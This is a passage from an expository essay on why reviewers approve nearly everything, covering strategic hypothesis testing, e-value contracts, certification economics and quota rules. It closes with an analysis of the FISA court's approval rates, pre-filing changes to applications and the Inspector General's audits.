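Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, give each applicant only a private estimate, written here as *u*, of the probability that its proposal is unsound. An applicant who cares only about average profit applies if the expected prize covers the cost:

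[*uq* + (1 − *u*)*p*] × *R* ≥ *K*

Rearranging gives a limit on how doubtful an applicant can be:

*u* ≤ (*pR* − *K*) / [(*p* − *q*)*R*]

Applying therefore still carries information, because it shows that the applicant's doubts are below this limit. But the limit can be very high, such as 94% in the 1,000-product example with the $100 million prize. A developer who thought its product had a 6% chance of working would still pay $10 million for the trial, because the prize is ten times the cost and a working product would probably pass. The threat of refusal deters hardly any developers except those who are nearly sure of failure.

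Shi and colleagues also derive a ceiling on the share of approved proposals that are unsound, and prove that some populations of applicants reach it. With the small prize the ceiling is 47%, whereas the share in the table is zero. The share gets as high as 47% only when the pool is full of developers who have almost no confidence in their products. If the prize were $20 million, a developer would apply only if it thought its product had at least a 53% chance of working, and the ceiling would fall to 4.7%.

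At the other extreme, suppose developers know only that half of all products are sound. They all apply whether the prize is large or small, and 94.7% of approved products are sound, as in the last row of the table. Applying then carries no information, and only the verdict separates sound products from unsound ones. A reviewer therefore needs well-informed applicants when relying on deterrence, but not when using a good test.

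Companies may also dislike gambling, which helps the regulator. A cautious company needs better odds before it will pay for a trial, so its application is a sign of greater confidence. Shi and colleagues estimate the effect for a company with $5 billion, a trial costing $200 million, and a drug that would earn $25 billion if it works and $800 million if it gets approved but doesn't work. The figures are ceilings on the share of approved drugs that don't work:

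| Chance of approving a drug that doesn't work | Company indifferent to risk | Highly risk-averse company |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0625% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.5% | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| 5% | 88.6% | 78.3% |

Caution lowers the ceiling in every row, but a stricter test lowers it much more. But a regulator that mistakes cautious companies for bold ones may set a test so strict that even companies with good drugs don't find it worth applying.

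### Cheap applications and empty threats

If applying is free, the deterrence condition cannot hold for any reviewer who sometimes approves unsound proposals. Even a small chance of a false approval then makes applying worthwhile, so applicants submit every unsound proposal. The applicant's costs therefore help make an approval informative, and making applying cheaper to help small companies with good products could make approvals less informative.

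Applicants who are bluffing will also look for ways to keep their costs down. Bates and colleagues point out that they would prefer small trials, which are cheaper and have more variable results. Extra attempts at a discount have a similar effect. With the $100 million prize and the 5% test, a developer of an unsound product who gets three independent chances for a single $10 million fee has a 14.3% chance that at least one succeeds, and an expected gain of about $4.3 million. (If each attempt costs another $10 million, repetition doesn't help, because every attempt loses $5 million on average.)

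The models also depend on applicants believing the threat of refusal. In the version by Shi and colleagues, the regulator publishes its threshold first and cannot change it afterwards. Suppose instead that applicants expect the reviewer to reverse some refusals. At the small prize, an unsound product is worth submitting once its total chance of approval exceeds 10%. The test alone gives it a 5% chance, so a reviewer expected to reverse more than one refusal in 19 would deter none of the developers in the example.

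That margin is uncomfortably small, especially since a reviewer who understands the model knows it is refusing only sound products, and so has a reason to relent each time.

Factors outside the review make bluffing less attractive than the simple condition suggests. Bates and colleagues list lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation, and insurers who won't pay much for a drug with marginal evidence. All of these reduce the value of a false approval, even if the reviewer is lenient. A good pool of submissions may therefore be partly due to the courts or the insurers, not only to the reviewer.

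### Would it pay to submit a placebo?

Bates and colleagues apply the deterrence condition to simplified versions of the FDA's rules, with a cost of $50 million for the final stage of trials. Their figures give a company's average gain or loss from submitting a drug that it knows to be a placebo:

| Rule | Chance of approving a placebo | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
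|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The two-trial rule deters bluffing for all but the most lucrative drugs, while the loosest rule barely deters it even for an ordinary drug. Bates and colleagues say that the FDA is usually stricter than the loosest rule, but that in extreme cases it has approved drugs on evidence that meets only that rule. The FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after one trial produced a statistically significant result and another did not.

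The calculation matters for proposals to relax the rules. A 2019 analysis by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving bad drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones, and recommended thresholds from 1% to 30% depending on the class of drug. Bates and colleagues object that it left out how a looser threshold would change which drugs companies test. Companies have a nearly endless supply of abandoned drug candidates, and they could revive many of them under a threshold that looks sensible for today's applications.

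Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, are closer to those who want looser rules. In their model, applicants choose how large a trial to run as well as whether to apply, and products vary in how much better they are than existing ones. They show that there is a critical threshold below which no unsound product is submitted. Some sound products are not submitted either, mostly those only slightly better than what is already available. Making the test stricter than the critical threshold deters more of these sound products without deterring any more unsound ones, so a regulator in this model has no reason to do so. The regulator may have reason to be more lenient if it is willing to accept some false approvals to get more good products.

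In their model, loosening the test can raise the refusal rate among sound applications, because products with a small advantage start to apply and often fail. A regulator who looked only at the applications might conclude that the change had backfired, even though fewer sound products went without approval overall.

Using rough public figures for costs and revenue, Hossain and colleagues find that the critical threshold is near the conventional 5% for drugs with about the median revenue in their class. For a cancer drug earning around $5 billion, they put it between 10% and 20%. They take the match with 5% as a sign that the model captures the economics of drug approval, but this is weak support because they have no data on which drugs companies decided not to submit, and statisticians used a 5% threshold long before drugs earned billions.

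Their results also seem to conflict with the placebo calculations. With a cost of $50 million and a prize of $5 billion, the deterrence condition requires a false-approval chance below 1%, not 10% or 20%. Most of the difference comes from the costs included. Hossain and colleagues use a median fixed cost of about $650 million for a cancer drug, which includes research and development, while Bates and colleagues count only the final trials.

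Either choice can be right, depending on when the company decides. At the start of development, nearly all the costs are still ahead, but the company has little idea whether the drug will work. By the time it can judge this well, it has already spent much of the money, which can no longer deter it from applying. Deterrence requires an applicant that knows a lot about its drug and still has a lot to spend, a combination that may be rare in drug development.

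### Rewards that grow with the evidence

A regulator can deter bluffing more flexibly if it can limit what applicants gain from approval as well as set the test. This approach uses *e-values*. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a nonnegative test statistic whose expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis is true. It can be read as the payout from a $1 bet against the null hypothesis, which doesn't make money on average if that hypothesis is true.

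Bates and colleagues propose giving a successful applicant a licence to earn up to the cost of the trial multiplied by an e-value. If the null hypothesis is that the drug doesn't work and the trial costs $10 million, a useless drug earns a licence worth at most $10 million on average, so a company can't expect to profit from submitting one. The company can choose among e-values before the trial. It could ask for a licence capped at $200 million if it gets a result that a useless drug would produce 5% of the time, or one capped at $1 billion for a result that a useless drug would produce 1% of the time. A company with a good drug and a billion-dollar market would want the second, so the test becomes stricter as the market gets larger, even if the regulator doesn't know what the market is worth.

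When a regulator doesn't know how many applicants have useless drugs, the contracts that provably give it the best worst-case outcome are exactly those that make it unprofitable to submit a drug known to be useless. Useless drugs might make up almost the whole pool, so if submitting them is even slightly profitable, the harm from false approvals can outweigh the benefits of the few good drugs.

The proposal asks for powers that some regulators lack. Bates and colleagues note that the FDA does not cap prices or profits.

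In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025) propose a menu of tests with different thresholds, costs and rewards, designed so that each applicant does best by picking the test meant for its level of confidence. The regulator can then apply a more lenient test to confident applicants and a stricter one to less confident ones, making the same trade-off between errors as it would if it knew their private estimates. An applicant's choice of test therefore carries information, as well as its decision to apply.

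The basic scheme treats a trial as a single event, but real trials run for months or years, and an applicant who sees the results as they come in may stop at a lucky moment. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, look for contracts under which an applicant with an unsound product cannot profit on average, however it decides when to stop. They show that if the regulator pays only at the end, the reward divided by the entry cost must be an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that remains an e-value whenever the applicant stops.

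Paying along the way is harder, because the evidence can fall after the regulator has paid, and the regulator can't take the money back. Their solution is to pay at milestones. The evidence starts at 1, and for an unsound product the chance that it ever reaches a level *a* is at most 1/*a*. With an entry fee of $10 million, the regulator could let the applicant earn $100 million when the evidence first reaches 20 and another $500 million when it first reaches 100. An unsound product would collect at most $5 million on average from each milestone, so the two together would at most cover the fee.

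Bates and colleagues had already designed a contract for trials with several stages, but the number of stages had to be fixed in advance. Chugg and colleagues allow a trial to go on indefinitely, though they assume that the applicant pays only once, at the start. Their guarantee also protects only the regulator. An applicant with a sound product may still find the contract unprofitable if the evidence builds up too slowly, because delay reduces the value of the rewards.

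## Why a reviewer may choose to pass almost everything

In the models of self-selection, the reviewer wants to keep unsound proposals out, but some reviewers have other aims. Credit-rating agencies and accounting firms, for example, often earn their fees from the companies whose securities and accounts they examine. Economists have modeled what such a reviewer would do if it could set its own standard, and in the best-known result it approves nearly everyone who pays.

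### A certifier that sells to the people it examines

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a monopoly certifier in a market where sellers know the quality of their goods but buyers don't. The certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will disclose, sellers decide whether to pay, and buyers then offer what they expect each good to be worth. In a class of such markets, the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it still captures a large share of the surplus.

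Suppose goods are worth anything from $0 to $100, spread evenly. Buyers can't tell the goods apart, so without a certifier they pay $50 for each. Now a certifier offers a certificate for just under $50 and gives it to every seller who pays. If buyers treat a good without a certificate as worthless, every seller is slightly better off paying. Since all the goods are then certified, the average certified good is worth $50, and buyers are right to pay that much. The certifier collects almost all the money buyers spend, and buyers learn nothing new about the goods.

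An empty certificate is worth $50 to every seller, but sellers of poor goods gain little from one that gives the good's exact value. A certifier that published exact values would therefore earn much less. Its best flat fee would be $25, which only sellers of goods worth more than $50 would pay, for an average of $12.50 per good on the market.

Every seller in the example gets a certificate, but the certifier's income depends on what would happen to a seller without one. Buyers would assume that an uncertified good is the worst, and *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) uses a version of this case to show that their belief need not be arbitrary. The seller of the worst good gains nothing from a certificate and can go without one, so the buyers are right. Certification here creates no value and only moves money from sellers to the certifier.

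The certifier therefore threatens to withhold approval from sellers who don't pay, rather than from sellers with poor goods. This threat leads all sellers to seek approval, whatever the quality of their goods, instead of keeping unsound proposals out as the deterrence condition does.

### When the certificate conveys nothing

Lizzeri's certificate conveys nothing about quality when every good on the market meets the minimum standard and every seller buys a certificate. In the notation for reviewers, *p* and *q* are then both 1. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, describe Lizzeri's optimal certificate as completely uninformative, while Lizzeri summarizes it as revealing whether quality meets a minimum. The two descriptions agree if no good falls below that minimum.

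Suppose instead that values run from −$20 to $80, because some goods do more harm than good. If the certifier passed everything, it could charge $30. If it refuses the fifth of goods with negative values, the rest are worth $40 on average, and it can charge $40 to four fifths of the sellers, or $32 per good on the market. A stricter standard earns less, such as $31.50 per good with a minimum value of $10. The certifier therefore refuses only the harmful goods. Sellers of those goods know they would fail and don't apply, so this certifier also approves every application it receives, but its certificate is informative.

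Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the first example, a rival could offer exact certificates for $5. The seller of a $90 good would switch, because they would keep $85 instead of almost nothing. Once the sellers of the best goods have switched, the average good with an empty certificate is worth less, so the sellers of the next best goods have a reason to switch too. This continues until only goods worth about $10 or less still have empty certificates. The process depends on buyers knowing what each certificate means. If buyers treated all certificates alike, sellers would choose the cheapest one.

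The result also depends on quality being fixed. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that when producers can invest in quality, a certifier must reveal something to give them a reason to do so. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier in such a market raises quality, but less than full information would. In their model, the certifier's best policy can range from full disclosure to partial, noisy disclosure. An empty certificate does have the advantage that nobody has a reason to bribe the certifier.

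### Information in the price

A certifier that tests nothing can still inform buyers if it charges different prices. In the model Celik and Strausz use, the seller doesn't know whether its good is of high or low quality but has a private estimate, θ, of the chance that the quality is high. Buyers choose how much to buy, and the right amount depends on quality. In their running example, the seller can earn θ² if buyers know its estimate, on a scale where a good known to be of high quality earns 1.

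Suppose the certifier offers the same empty certificate at every price from 0 to 1 and makes each seller's choice public. A seller with an estimate of 60% pays 0.36. Buyers infer the 60% from the price, buy accordingly, and pay the seller 0.36. Every seller breaks even whichever price it picks, so none gains by lying. With estimates spread evenly from 0 to 1, the certifier earns 0.33 on average, compared with 0.25 from a single empty certificate. It earns more because buyers make better choices when they know the estimate, and the certifier keeps the gain.

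Here everyone receives the same word, "certified", and all the information is in the price, much as it was in the approval dates when Reviewer E approved everything at different speeds. This simple version is fragile because sellers do equally well whether they lie or tell the truth.

The certifier has less reason to find out what the seller doesn't know. Celik and Strausz show that offering informative tests to sellers with low estimates makes those contracts attractive to sellers with high estimates, who are more likely to get a good result. The certifier would have to let those sellers keep more money to stop them from switching, so it restricts testing even when testing is free. In the running example it does no testing, and the market generates 0.33 on average instead of the 0.5 it would generate with perfect information.

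### A test designed to get a yes

Sometimes the interested party designs the test. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full outcome honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation was designed.

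Suppose the judge knows that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. She acquits everyone without an investigation and convicts 30 after a perfect one. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. An incriminated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, assuming she convicts at even odds. She therefore convicts 60 people.

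In terms of approvals, *p* is 1 and *q* is 3/7, so a yes has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which turns prior odds of 3 to 7 into even odds. The judge would stop convicting if the investigation incriminated any more innocent people, and the prosecutor would lose convictions if it incriminated fewer.

The investigation provides 0.28 bits of information, nearly twice as much as Reviewer B's verdicts, but it has no decision value for the judge and benefits only the prosecutor. The judge is right 70 times out of 100 if she acquits everyone. She does no better by following the investigation, because she is then right about the 40 people it clears and 30 of the 60 it incriminates.

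The same reasoning applies to any audience that acts on an approval when the chance that a proposal is sound is at least *t*. If the base rate *b* is below *t*, an applicant who designs the test will pass every sound proposal and set

*q* = *b*(1 − *t*) / [(1 − *b*)*t*]

With a base rate of 30% and an audience that needs 90% confidence, *q* is about 5%, and the test passes 33 proposals in 100 instead of 60. A more demanding audience therefore gets a better test from the same self-interested applicant. If the base rate is already above *t*, the applicant gains nothing from a test that some proposals could fail. For example, if 80% of a company's products are sound and customers will buy when they are 75% confident that a product is sound, the company does best with no test or with one that passes everything.

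### Tests that sellers choose and results they can hide

The prosecutor cannot hide a disappointing result, but many sellers can. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) study a seller who initially knows no more than buyers, picks a test in private, and then decides whether to disclose the result. Tests sometimes produce no usable result, so a seller who fails can claim to have no result. Their example is a PhD student on the job market who doesn't mention any response from a journal to a paper. The journal may have rejected the paper or not yet replied, or the student may never have submitted it.

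When a seller discloses nothing, buyers set a price that allows for the chance that the good failed a test. DeMarzo and colleagues prove that sellers choose the test that makes this price as low as possible, which they call the minimum principle. If buyers always knew which test a seller had taken, the seller would receive the good's worth on average, whatever the test. But suppose buyers expect test A, and silence after test B would justify a lower price. A seller could secretly take B, disclose a good result, and stay silent after a bad one to collect the higher price that goes with A. Sellers can't do this if they already use the test with the lowest price for silence.

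This explains why pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such markets. The price buyers pay when a seller discloses nothing depends only on the results that sellers hide. Merging all the results they disclose into a single "pass" doesn't change that price, so a pass/fail test serves the seller as well as a detailed one, and the seller will prefer it if it is cheaper or more likely to produce a usable result.

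Sellers also choose tests that are too easy to pass. In the earlier example of goods worth from $0 to $100, if one test in five produces no usable result, the minimum principle gives a pass mark of about $31, so 69% of goods with a usable result pass. A pass mark of about $57 would make buyers' estimates most accurate, measured by average squared error. If only one test in a hundred produced no usable result, sellers would choose a pass mark of about $9, and 91% of goods with a result would pass. DeMarzo and colleagues note that if tests always worked, sellers would want the lowest mark possible, and a pass could carry as little information as Lizzeri's certificate.

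A regulator could therefore improve buyers' information by imposing a minimum standard. A monopoly certifier would also set a higher pass mark than sellers would choose, but fewer sellers would take the test because of its fee.

### When a vaguer grade informs the public better

A certifier may use only two grades to serve the public rather than the sellers. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014), in *Coarse Grades*, consider a certifier that measures quality exactly and wants only to inform the public. Applying is voluntary and takes the seller time and effort. A seller with a middling good won't apply if the certifier will publish the good's exact quality, but may apply if the good can share a "pass" with better ones.

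The table uses their formulas for evenly spread quality, with values from $0 to $100 and an application cost of $40. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between a good's true value and the public's estimate.

| What the certifier publishes | Who applies | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | $29 |
| The exact value | Goods worth over $80 | $21 |
| "Pass" for goods worth over $50 | Goods worth over $50 | $14 |
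| "Pass" from $40 to $80, exact value above that | Goods worth over $40 | $10 |

Publishing less about each applicant more than doubles the number of applicants, and the public gains more than it loses. The last scheme, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call honors grading, beats exact grading whenever the application cost is low enough that sellers would apply for an exact grade. Simple pass/fail grading beats exact grading only when applying costs more than about $31. For some other distributions of quality, pass/fail grading is the best scheme when applying is expensive enough.

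The pass/fail certifier in the table has the same approval record as Lizzeri's, because only sellers who will pass apply. But it leaves half the goods on the market uncertified, while Lizzeri's uninformative certificate covers practically all of them.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries. Only 5 of these gave exact grades or more than a few levels, whereas all 5 mandatory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the appliance's energy use. The pattern fits both their explanation and the theory that sellers prefer easy pass/fail tests. They acknowledge that it may also arise because governments require labels where quality is easy to measure.

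Asseyer and Weksler reach a similar conclusion for sellers who don't know their own quality and buy tests from a monopolist. If the test is very precise, the monopolist sets a high fee and only some sellers buy it. A regulator can increase the information available to the market by making the test less precise, with the worst results merged into one grade. Every seller then buys the test and discloses the result. Asseyer and Weksler note that only about half of US municipal bonds have a credit rating, while Energy Star has reached 96% of the US dishwasher market. Coverage that high, like any very high approval rate, limits how much a shopper can learn from the label, though the standard may already have changed which dishwashers manufacturers make.

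In most of these models, the reviewer is lenient because of who pays or who designs the test, and researchers have since run a randomised trial that changed who pays the auditor. But a reviewer with no financial interest in approval can also approve too much.

### Refusals that lose their appeal

Suppose a plant costs $100 million to build and will be worth $150 million to the public if its safety systems are good, but only $60 million if they are poor. Before construction, a reviewer should refuse the poor plant, which would lose $40 million. After construction, the $100 million has already been spent, and refusing the plant would lose another $60 million. A reviewer who decides on the merits at that point will approve it. A builder who expects this has little reason to pay for good safety systems.

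The reviewer would do better if it could convince the builder in advance that it would refuse a poor plant. That requires *commitment*, an arrangement that makes the reviewer carry out a refusal it would rather avoid when the time comes.

Commitment also affects how much evidence applicants provide. Suppose one company submits 100 proposals, of which 80 are sound, and the public gains 1 from each sound proposal that goes ahead and loses 1 from each unsound one. The company could run a perfect test but doesn't have to. Without evidence, a reviewer who judges each case on its merits approves everything, because each proposal has an 80% chance of being sound. The company knows that testing would lead to 20 refusals, so it doesn't test. The public then gains 60 instead of the 80 it would gain with a perfect test.

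One remedy is a *quota rule*, which fixes the share of approvals in advance. If the reviewer must approve exactly 80 proposals, testing can't change how many approvals the company gets. If the company cares at all about which proposals are sound, it will run the best test it can, and the public gains 80. The rule also obliges the reviewer to approve 80 proposals when the evidence supports fewer, which a simple cap does not.

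Bergemann, Gan and Li (2026), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, prove that rules of this kind are the best available to a reviewer who doesn't know what tests the applicant can run or how strongly the applicant prefers one verdict. The best rule is the one with the smallest worst-case *regret*, the gap between what the reviewer gets and what it could have got had it known these things. A reviewer who judges case by case can lose the whole value of full information, which is 20 in the example. The best quota in that example is about 87 approvals, with a worst-case loss of about 7.6.

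The reviewer could instead threaten to refuse everything unless the company runs the best possible test. That works just as well if the reviewer knows which tests are possible. But if it demands a test the company can't run, it has to refuse all the proposals, including the sound ones.

The idea of the proof is that any rule better than the best quota would have to approve different shares of proposals depending on the quality of the evidence. Some applicant would then prefer the share approved when evidence is weak, and would supply weak evidence to get it.

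The theorem assumes that the applicant shares the reviewer's aims to some extent. An applicant who cares only about approvals neither gains nor loses by testing under a quota. Bergemann and colleagues show that if such an applicant chooses the less helpful option when indifferent, the best quota is the one that suits the weakest evidence, which in the example means approving all 100.

In *Screening for Choice Sets*, Gan and Li (2026) derive a true cap for a case in which fewer than half of proposals are sound, so a reviewer with no evidence would refuse. Suppose 30% are sound. A company with a test that is right 70% of the time gets a positive result for 42% of proposals, and half of those are sound, which is just enough for approval. A company with a perfect test gets a positive result for only 30%. If the reviewer judged each case on its merits, the company with the perfect test would benefit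 from hiding how accurate it is.

Gan and Li's solution is a quota with a minimum standard. The reviewer approves the best-supported proposals first, stops at the quota, and never approves one that is more likely to be unsound than sound. With a quota of 35%, the company with the weaker test gets 35 approvals per 100 proposals instead of 42. The company with the perfect test also gets 35, by mixing 5 unsound proposals in with its 30 sound ones. The reviewer knowingly accepts those 5 so that the company has no reason to hide the better test.

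### What a quota costs when nearly everything is sound

A quota has to suit the pool of proposals it is applied to. The table shows what the public gains from 100 proposals when a sound one counts as 1 and an unsound one as -1.

| | 80 of 100 sound | 99 of 100 sound |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all, with no evidence | 60 | 98 |
| Quota of 80, perfect evidence | 80 | 80 |
| Quota of 80, no evidence | 48 | 78.4 |

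In the second pool, a quota of 80 makes the reviewer refuse 19 proposals it knows to be sound, and the public would do better with no review. The best quota under Bergemann and colleagues' criterion rises to about 99.5, which reduces the worst-case loss only from 1 to about 0.5.

The calculation changes if an unsound proposal is very harmful. If the harm is 50 instead of 1, approving everything in the second pool yields 49, while a quota of 99 approvals with a perfect test yields 99. With no test, the same quota lowers the yield by only about 0.5 compared with approving everything. But the reviewer would have to know the base rate almost exactly and keep to the quota even in a year when all 100 proposals looked sound.

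## What approval records show

A reviewer may approve nearly everything because applicants hold back proposals that would fail, or because the reviewer passes whatever arrives. Both explanations predict the same approval rate, so telling them apart requires other records. Two useful sets come from US courts, one on secret surveillance orders and the other on ordinary search warrants in Utah.

### Eleven refusals in 33,900 requests

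Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to decide whether federal agencies may wiretap or search people for intelligence purposes. Eleven federal judges sit on it and take turns on duty, a week at a time. The hearings are *ex parte*, meaning the judge hears only one side, in this case the government's. The target doesn't know about the application.

Between 1979 and 2012, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court denied 11 of the 33,900 requests it received from agencies, an approval rate of 99.97%. Clarke, who reports these figures in the 2014 essay *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, criticizes the usual interpretation of them. Journalists, legal scholars and members of Congress had taken the rate as evidence that the court wasn't doing its job, and both houses were considering bills to reform it.

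With so few refusals, the verdicts could not have carried much information about individual requests. A yes-or-no verdict with 11 refusals in 33,900 requests has an entropy of about 0.004 bits, which is the most it could convey about whether a request was sound. This is less than 3% of what Reviewer B's verdicts convey in the example of 100 proposals. If 99% of the requests were sound, an approval could raise an observer's confidence that a request was sound from 99% to at most 99.03%.

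The court may still have achieved something, but if anything kept unsound requests out, it did so before the final verdict.

### Why losing requests may never arrive

Clarke argues that government lawyers screen their own requests, filing mainly those they expect the court to approve. An application takes time and money, and a lawyer who keeps appearing before the same few judges doesn't want to be embarrassed by a bad one. The agencies also know the court well, having filed tens of thousands of requests. And before the government files a final application, a staff attorney usually tells it whether the judge is inclined to approve.

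When both sides of an ordinary lawsuit can predict the result, they have a reason to settle. An agency that wants a wiretap has no opposing party to settle with, so it can only file the request or do without. It therefore files the requests it expects the court to approve.

The preliminary ruling matters most to the argument. Suppose agencies had to file without one, and a good application had an 80% chance of success, a very good one 90% and an excellent one 99%. Agencies would still file many applications that were only good, and the approval rate would be well below 99.97%. An agency that can learn the judge's view in advance can improve a weak application until it will pass, or drop it.

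Without that step, Clarke's account would be much weaker. Government lawyers could learn very little about what a court will refuse from eleven refusals in 33 years. If they do know, they must have learned it mainly from what judges and their staff told them about drafts.

Clarke claims only that the approval rate is not, by itself, evidence of neglect, and that seems right. It isn't evidence of diligence either.

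### Ordinary wiretaps

Clarke tests the argument on other procedures in which a judge or official hears only the applicant:

| Procedure | Period | Requests | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court orders | 1979–2012 | 33,900 | 99.97% |
| Wiretaps in criminal investigations | 1968–2012 | 50,419 | 99.93% |
| Search warrants with delayed notice to the target | Year to September 2008 | 763 | 99.6% |
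| Re-examinations of patents | 1981–2013 | 12,874 | 92% |
| Domestic-abuse restraining orders in Connecticut | July 2009–July 2013 | | 90% |

The wiretap figure implies only about 35 refusals in 44 years. Clarke uses it against two other explanations of the surveillance court's record. James Carr, a former judge of the court, had attributed the high approval rate to the low legal standard of proof for intelligence surveillance. But applications for delayed-notice warrants must meet an extra requirement, and judges approve nearly all of those too. Some journalists had pointed to the number of Republican appointees on the court, but the judges who approve criminal wiretaps are politically much more mixed and have almost the same approval rate.

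The last two rows fit Clarke's theory rather well, perhaps better than he says. People seeking a restraining order have often never applied for one before and get no preliminary ruling, so they should be worse at predicting the result, and about one request in ten fails. But the legal tests also differ, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Judges may be rubber-stamping criminal wiretaps as well, which would weaken the comparison. Clarke calls this objection credible, but answers that critics should then be arguing about one-sided hearings in general, not about one secret court. He also notes that intelligence surveillance mostly lacks a later check that criminal wiretaps usually face, which might matter. Prosecutors usually use criminal wiretap evidence at trial, where the defendant can ask the judge to exclude it. So the table shows that a very high approval rate is normal when only one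 side is heard, but not whether this is because the applications are good or because the judges are lax.

### What happens to drafts

The surveillance court's rules require the government to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. Staff attorneys write an analysis for the judge on duty, who forms a preliminary view. After hearing that view, the government can add information, change the request or withdraw it before filing a final version.

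For decades, published statistics on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court covered only final applications. In the court's *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (2013), presiding judge Reggie Walton wrote that the government altered many applications before final submission and withheld others altogether, often after learning that a judge would not approve them. He had started counting the changes, and from July to September 2013 the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes, excluding corrections of typing errors, in 24.4% of matters. These were changes to either the information the government supplied or the powers the court granted.

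Lin (2015), in *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"*, gives the usual statistics for the same year as 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance, with no denials and 34 modifications. That is a modification rate of 2.1%, less than a tenth of Walton's figure.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 24.4% figure. Edward Snowden's leaks had made the court front-page news in June 2013, and Techdirt's *FISA Court Argues To Senate That It's Not A Rubber Stamp* (2013) objected that by July the judges knew they were being watched. Walton believed the three months were typical, but he had no earlier count to compare them with. Lawfare, a site on national-security law, stressed that the court was trying to measure conversations that are usually informal, which makes any count partly a matter of judgement. The figure also puts all substantive changes in one category, so adding a missing fact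 about a suspect's address would presumably count the same as removing a suspect from the order.

Lin concedes that critics can also point to the other 76% of matters. He thinks the change from "over 99%" to 76% makes a big difference. It does if the charge is that the court never interferes, but a reviewer who changes a quarter of applications could still be missing most of the bad ones. The number does show that the court was not a constant procedure, since it withheld approval from many applications in the form the government first submitted.

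### One year, two counts

Since 2015, federal law has required court administrators to publish their own figures, including how many applications the court granted, modified and denied, as the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* sets out. They count proposed applications. The Department of Justice (2026) still reports on final ones, but it now prints the administrators' figures alongside. For 2025 the two counts were:

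| | Final applications for electronic surveillance | Proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical search |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 250 | 257 |
| Approved as submitted | 242 | 157 |
| Approved with modifications | 8 | 82 |
| Denied in part | None reported | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |

The columns don't cover exactly the same requests. The government filed 254 final applications for surveillance or search, four of which involved only physical searches. There were 257 proposed applications, and the difference is probably the three that the court denied in full.

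By the department's count, the court approved every application and changed 3% of them, while by the administrators' count it approved 61% as submitted. Unlike the department, the administrators count proposals that the government withdrew after hearing they would fail, so their figures include cases in which the court withheld approval without formally refusing.

The two counts differ even more on requests for business records, though there were only three. The court approved all three without modification in the department's count of final applications, but modified all three in the administrators' count.

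The labels in approval records can also hide disagreement. The Department of Justice (2003) reported that the court had received 1,228 applications in 2002 and approved 1,226. It described the other two as "approved as modified", but the government had appealed both to a higher court, arguing that they were partial denials. A reader who counted those two as approvals would have missed the most serious disagreement of the year.

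An outsider can learn about the court from the better figures, but not about any particular order. Nobody outside can see which 157 proposals passed unchanged, so someone who wanted to know whether one wiretap was justified would have to treat all the approvals alike. The figures also depend on how the government drafts. A flawed draft matters less to an agency than a failed final application, so the agency might include powers it doesn't expect to get, or send in unfinished work and let the court's staff find the gaps. Either habit would raise the modification rate without making the court any stricter.

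### Errors the judges could not see

The court's questions improve an application only if the problem is visible in its text. To look for other problems, the Justice Department's Inspector General has compared approved applications with the FBI's own files.

In December 2019 the Inspector General reported at least 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The court had approved all four. Because this case was politically charged and not chosen at random, the Inspector General also examined a wider sample of 29 applications concerning Americans, and reported on it in March 2020. FBI agents are supposed to keep a file of documents that support each factual statement in an application. The FBI couldn't find the file for four of the 29. Auditors found apparent errors or unsupported statements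 in each of the other 25, with an average of about 20 per application.

The department and the FBI later reviewed the sample and considered only a few of the errors material, though they were assessing their own work. If they were right, most of the approvals would have stood.

The audits expose a gap in Clarke's account. An agency that knows what a judge needs to see can gather better evidence or leave out facts that would weaken its case. Both lead to high approval rates and fewer awkward questions. Even a careful judge has no good way to tell which one the agency did if they hear only from the government.

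The audits also can't give *q*, the chance of approving an unsound application, because they cover only approved applications and leave out the unsound ones that the court stopped or the government withdrew.

### Three minutes a warrant

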